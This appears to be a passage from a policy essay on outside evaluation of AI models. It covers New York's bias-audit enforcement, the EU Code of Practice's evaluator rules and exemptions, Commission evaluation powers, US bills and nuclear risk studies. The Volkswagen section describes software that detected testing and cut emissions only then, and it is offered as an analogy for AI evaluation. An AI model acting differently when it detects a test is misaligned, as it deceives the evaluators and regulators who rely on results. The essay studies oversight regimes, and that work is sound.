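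The department had found the 32 companies in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Using outsiders' research to decide where to look is sensible for a regulator and takes few resources. However, those publications listed only companies that had posted an audit, so the department checked employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had posted nothing.

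Sources disagree on whether the department could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tries it. Even without that power, the department could have examined the published audits more carefully. DLA Piper notes that the department did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office.

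The Comptroller's review was itself an outside assessment of a regulator. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, keep better records of complaints and get technical advice. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources.

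The shortage of resources may well be real. But a department that waits for complaints without asking why few arrive is unlikely to find widespread non-compliance, even if it exists. The department also refused the recommendations most likely to lead to fines, so the share it accepted overstates the review's effect. The Government Accountability Office's implementation rate has the same weakness.

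### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes it harder for developers that sign it to say nothing about outside evaluations. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most advanced models and sets out what the commitment to independent external evaluation involves.

An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. Developers must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which is longer than OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving their testers.

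Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports earlier discussion of dropping outside evaluation from the Code. The final version kept it, with two exceptions.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as an existing "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
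2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones at the same time. If the company demonstrates that the large model is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it has little more to do on them. This is a reasonable way to save scarce evaluators for the most capable models. But the developer itself compares the models, using benchmarks the Code calls "light-weight", so a developer that underestimates a new model may exempt it from the outside test that could have corrected the mistake. The model used for comparison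 can also be one the developer released before the Code existed, even if outsiders never tested it.

The other exception is for a developer that searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface proposed a stricter rule that would excuse a developer only if a four-week search failed. It also wanted the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, to accredit assessors. This would help developers judge who is qualified, which is hard in a field with so few specialists.

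### What a signatory does with a bad result

Under the Code, a developer can go ahead with a model only if it decides the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and may have to restrict, delay or withdraw it. This resembles the fifth step of adoption, in which a result decides an action, except that the developer itself writes and applies the criteria for what is acceptable. An outside evaluator's finding is one of several things the developer considers, so the developer can decide that its own tests are more convincing.

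The Code's reporting rules may matter more. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, in which it must state whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. Developers' system cards have rarely included this information. The developer must also explain how it chose the evaluators and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer must justify that.

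A developer could still write that it "carefully considered" an evaluator's findings, which would tell the AI Office very little. An official would learn more by asking which result would have delayed the release. The AI Office can then compare the answer with the evaluators' reports, which the public often cannot do.

The Code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They cannot delay publication of evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless there is an exceptional need, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. These terms are much better for evaluators than those in OpenAI's testing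 contracts. However, developers do not have to offer this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

The AI Office starts enforcing the underlying law in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

*Article 92* of the AI Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. The office can do so to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate severe risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

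The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and it can make the developer turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps their test questions private.

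This goes well beyond the access that OpenAI gives its embedded assessors. The Commission chooses the experts through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary public procurement. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Developers therefore cannot choose their assessors. Stopping firms from choosing their auditors was also part of the reform that made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat trial.

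The Commission may have difficulty finding independent experts. It has to consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about testing frontier models tend to have such contracts. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI. The rules do not automatically exclude them, but if the Commission applied the rules strictly, it would be left with less experienced candidates, and if it applied them loosely, developers would have grounds to object.

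If an evaluation points to a breach of the Act, the Commission can begin proceedings that may end in a fine. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before those proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so an alarming test score alone may not be enough.

| | Who picks the assessor | Who sees the results | What follows a bad finding |
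|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The public, in a summary | No penalty from the city, but possible use in a discrimination case |
| EU Code | The developer, from qualified independent evaluators | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality; evaluators control publication of their reports | The developer weighs it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission, and the developer if the Commission uses the results in a case against it | Possible fine; in urgent cases, an order to keep the model off the market |

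### American laws and bills

American states have mostly asked frontier developers to publish information about their own safety work. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Illinois SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits, but these would not begin until 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how developers respond to them.

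Two California bills from 2025 were meant to build up the auditing profession. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm those models caused. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer that received a bad finding could have kept selling its model and would have lost little beyond the legal protection. Developers could also have chosen their certifier, which would have encouraged them to look for a lenient one. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help a company find an auditor but would not require it to act on the auditor's findings.

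The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it and then ignored its assessor would risk embarrassment but would not break the law.

### When regulators act on outsiders' findings

In the Volkswagen emissions case, an uninvited assessment led to enforcement. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and one of them emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

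The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars. California's regulator then repeated the tests and found that the repaired cars still emitted too much pollution. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and reduced emissions only then.

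The regulators could compare the results with a legal limit and had the equipment and staff to repeat the measurements, and Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its next cars. AI regulators often lack these advantages. AI evaluations seldom have an agreed limit, and small choices in the method can change the result enormously, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A regulator would have trouble defending a fine based on such a figure.

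A regulator's evidence also has to withstand a challenge from the company. Under the Commission's procedures, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. It receives redacted copies of the documents mentioned in those findings, and a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions. This access is fair to the developer, but it can conflict with an assessor's need to keep test questions secret. If the Commission relied on a test like AVERI's evaluation of Gemini, the developer's experts might ask to examine questions that AVERI had worked hard to hide. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but withholding the main evidence would make its case harder to defend.

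Regulators that lack specialists can hire them. In 2025 the EU's AI Office issued a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it test for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A contractor's findings are more likely to be useful to the regulator than an unrequested report, because the regulator has already said what it wants to know. But the regulator still needs staff who can tell good work from bad. New York's department had the bias audits and missed most of the potential problems in them.

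A contractor can also become less independent after a regulator has chosen it. In February 2025 the American government's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, approved the data company Scale AI as an outside evaluator of AI models. Four months later Meta, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Scale later tested Meta's Muse Spark model. A regulator would have good reason not to rely on Scale's tests of models from Meta or its competitors, although the purchase does not prove that the tests are biased.

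### Nuclear power's risk studies

American nuclear regulators faced similar problems with outside expertise half a century earlier. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear plants, began a large study of how likely a serious accident was. It chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. The final version of the Reactor Safety Study appeared in October 1975, after a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over as regulator.

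Rasmussen's team drew trees of possible events, like Phillips's decision tree but without the decisions. Each tree started with a failure, such as a leaking pipe, and branched according to whether each safety system worked. If a leak occurs once in 100 years of a reactor's operation and the emergency pumps then fail one time in 1,000, the two would coincide about once in 100,000 years. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If a single loss of power can cause the leak and also stop the pumps, the true risk may be far higher.

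The study concluded that serious accidents were very unlikely, and its summary compared the danger from nuclear plants with that from meteorites. Critics thought this was false reassurance. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method and recommended that the NRC use the method more widely, but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties and that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

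Politics made it harder for the NRC to take the useful half of this advice. Supporters of nuclear power had used the study to argue that plants were safe, so people discussed its estimate of total risk more than its list of weak points. That list could have helped the regulator most, because the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had focused on.

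Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The study had drawn attention to this kind of danger, though it had not examined that plant or predicted that accident. Official inquiries called for more work of this sort, and the NRC and the industry soon took up the method again. The evidence for the method had hardly changed between January and March 1979, but the accident had made it harder to ignore.

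In November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Generic Letter 88-20, which asked every operator to examine its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, using its own staff as much as possible. Engineers who knew the plant were to take part in both the analysis and the technical review, so that what they learned could be used in procedures and training. The NRC was asking for something close to a requisite model, one that the people responsible for a decision help to build. Operators could still use consultants, but a consultant's report that nobody at the plant understood would not have met this aim.

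By 1997, when the NRC published its review of the results, operators had submitted 75 studies covering 108 reactors. They reported hundreds of improvements they had made or were considering, including changes to equipment and emergency procedures. This is a much better record of adoption than the Reactor Safety Study had in its first years. It does not prove that involving staff made the difference, because the NRC had asked all the operators to do the same thing at the same time, and they knew that it would read the results and could order changes.

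The studies were hard to compare. The NRC had let each operator decide what counted as a "vulnerability", and most said their plant had none. Some of the differences in estimated risk came from different assumptions. If AI regulators asked developers' staff to build risk models in the same way, the staff would probably understand the results better than they would an outsider's report. But the regulator would need its own specialists to check the assumptions, since a developer that owns its risk model also has an interest in a low estimate.
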